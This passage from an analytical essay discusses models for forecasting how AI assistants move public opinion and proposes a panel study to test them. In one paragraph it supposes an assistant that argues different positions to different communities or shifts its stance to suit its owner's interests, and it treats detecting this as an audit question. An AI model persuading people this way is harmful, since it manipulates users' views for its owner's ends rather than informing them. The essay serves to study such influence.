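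These two quantities determine how far opinion moves. Whether rivals bring people together or divide them depends more on how much their audiences overlap and how similar their positions are. Surveys could ask people which assistants they use, to show whether they choose products that match their politics. Positions are harder to measure, because a model's stated opinions are a poor guide to how it edits. An audit should therefore also examine how assistants edit and explain other people's posts.

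The first effects of AI would differ between the predictions. This table starts with the two communities at the resting point they reach without AI, adds assistants with a weight of 0.1, and shows the changes after one round:

| Assistants | Change in the average | Change in the gap between communities | Difference between neighbours who use different assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at 0.8 | +0.028 | −0.015 | Does not arise |
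| Rivals at 0 and 0.8 with random audiences | None | −0.015 | 0.056 |
| Rivals at 0 and 0.8, each used by the nearer community | None | +0.041 | Does not arise |

Forecasters would need to track both the average opinion and the gap between groups. The average alone would not distinguish rival assistants whose effects cancel out from rivals that divide the population, and the gap alone would not distinguish a shared assistant from rivals with random audiences. If people also have a confidence range, another early sign would be that users far from an assistant's position stop responding to it while those nearby keep moving toward it.

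The fourth prediction is that the outcome follows the persuaders' aims. Forecasters can't recognise this from opinions alone, because one company could produce the outcome in any row of the table. Evidence would have to come from the assistants themselves. For example, an audit might find that one product argues for different positions in different communities, or that its position changes when its owner's interests do.

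### Whether to use a model that has not passed a test

Some critics would say that an unvalidated model only adds false precision. The four models that Moor-Smith and Carpentras tested on the European Social Survey did no better than assuming no change. A forecast of 0.076 looks like a measurement, but a different choice of rule could have produced anything from 0 to 0.4. Someone who already expects AI to be dangerous can get an alarming number by choosing low stubbornness, and a sceptic can get a reassuring one by choosing high stubbornness.

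Forecasters who reject formal models still use a cruder, unwritten one. Suppose someone reasons that a conversation with AI moves people by 9.4 points and half the country uses AI, so national opinion will shift by 4.7 points. This assumes that every user has the persuasive conversation, that the effect doesn't fade, that no rival argues the other side and that people don't influence one another. In the models' terms, it sets the amplification factor to 1. The factor could be higher or lower, but readers can't question the assumption unless the forecaster states it.

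The second argument is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't make the resulting numbers reliable. Forecasters can use the models to work out which conditions would change the outcome, and use the no-change model as the baseline for the size of any shift. Moor-Smith and Carpentras explain why a baseline is necessary. A model with an error of 4.8 is better than one with an error of 5.0, but both are worse than a purely random model with an error of 2.3.

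Even a correct model can be less accurate than a forecast of no change when opinions barely move. Moor-Smith and Carpentras give the example of a survey period in which only two people meet and change their opinions. The no-change forecast is wrong about those two. The correct model predicts that two people will meet, but if it picks the wrong two, it is wrong about four people. A fair test therefore needs questions on which opinions are likely to move and an influence that the forecaster can measure.

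### A study that could beat the no-change model

A panel survey, which interviews the same people repeatedly, could provide such a test if it ran before and after a change in a widely used assistant. Companies make such changes anyway. LinkedIn, for example, withdrew its AI feature for improving posts after more than two years. A company that rewrites its assistant's instructions could change the assistant's position on many questions overnight.

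The researchers would start several months before the change. They would ask participants perhaps twenty political questions, record which assistants they use and how often, and recruit some of the participants' friends. They would also audit the assistant's position on each question before and after the change. The questions on which its position stayed the same would let them measure how much opinion shifts for other reasons. They would estimate each model's parameters from the early interviews and a small persuasion experiment, then publish its forecast before the new version reached users.

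Ideally, the company would introduce the change in some regions before others, in random order. Randomly choosing individual users would be easier but could hide most of the effect. Suppose a random half of each community in the example uses an assistant at 0.8 with a weight of 0.1, and the rest use none. In the long run, users move up by 0.054 on average. Non-users move up by 0.029 because they listen to users, so the difference between the groups is only 0.025. If everyone used the assistant, the average would rise by 0.076, about three times that difference.

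The strongest test of the models is how well they predict the opinions of users' friends who don't use the assistant themselves. If AI affects only the people who use it, these friends' opinions should not change. Each opinion dynamics model would therefore have to beat two simple forecasts, one in which nobody's opinion changes and one in which users move towards the assistant but people don't influence each other. Explained variance, the score that Moor-Smith and Carpentras used, works for both comparisons.

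A study needs more participants to detect a smaller effect. If the change in a person's answer between interviews has a standard deviation of 0.2, a study would need about 800 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.028. It would need about 6,300 per group for 0.01 and about 70,000 for 0.003. Randomising by region would require more people, because people in the same region share many influences.

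Reversing the change in some regions after six months would show whether opinions drift back, and so whether the Friedkin-Johnsen or the DeGroot model fits better.

According to the safety report, testing manipulation in realistic settings raises ethical problems. Researchers would avoid some of these problems by studying changes that companies already plan to make, but they would need the companies' usage data. Regulators might help them get it. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* describes a meeting on 17 July 2026 at which the European Commission's AI Office discussed how information on real-world use could support assessments of systemic risk.

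If no model beat the no-change forecast even on questions where the assistant's position had clearly moved, the most likely explanation would be that people give the assistant very little weight in ordinary use. Forecasters should then expect similar shifts in its position to have very little effect on people's opinions.
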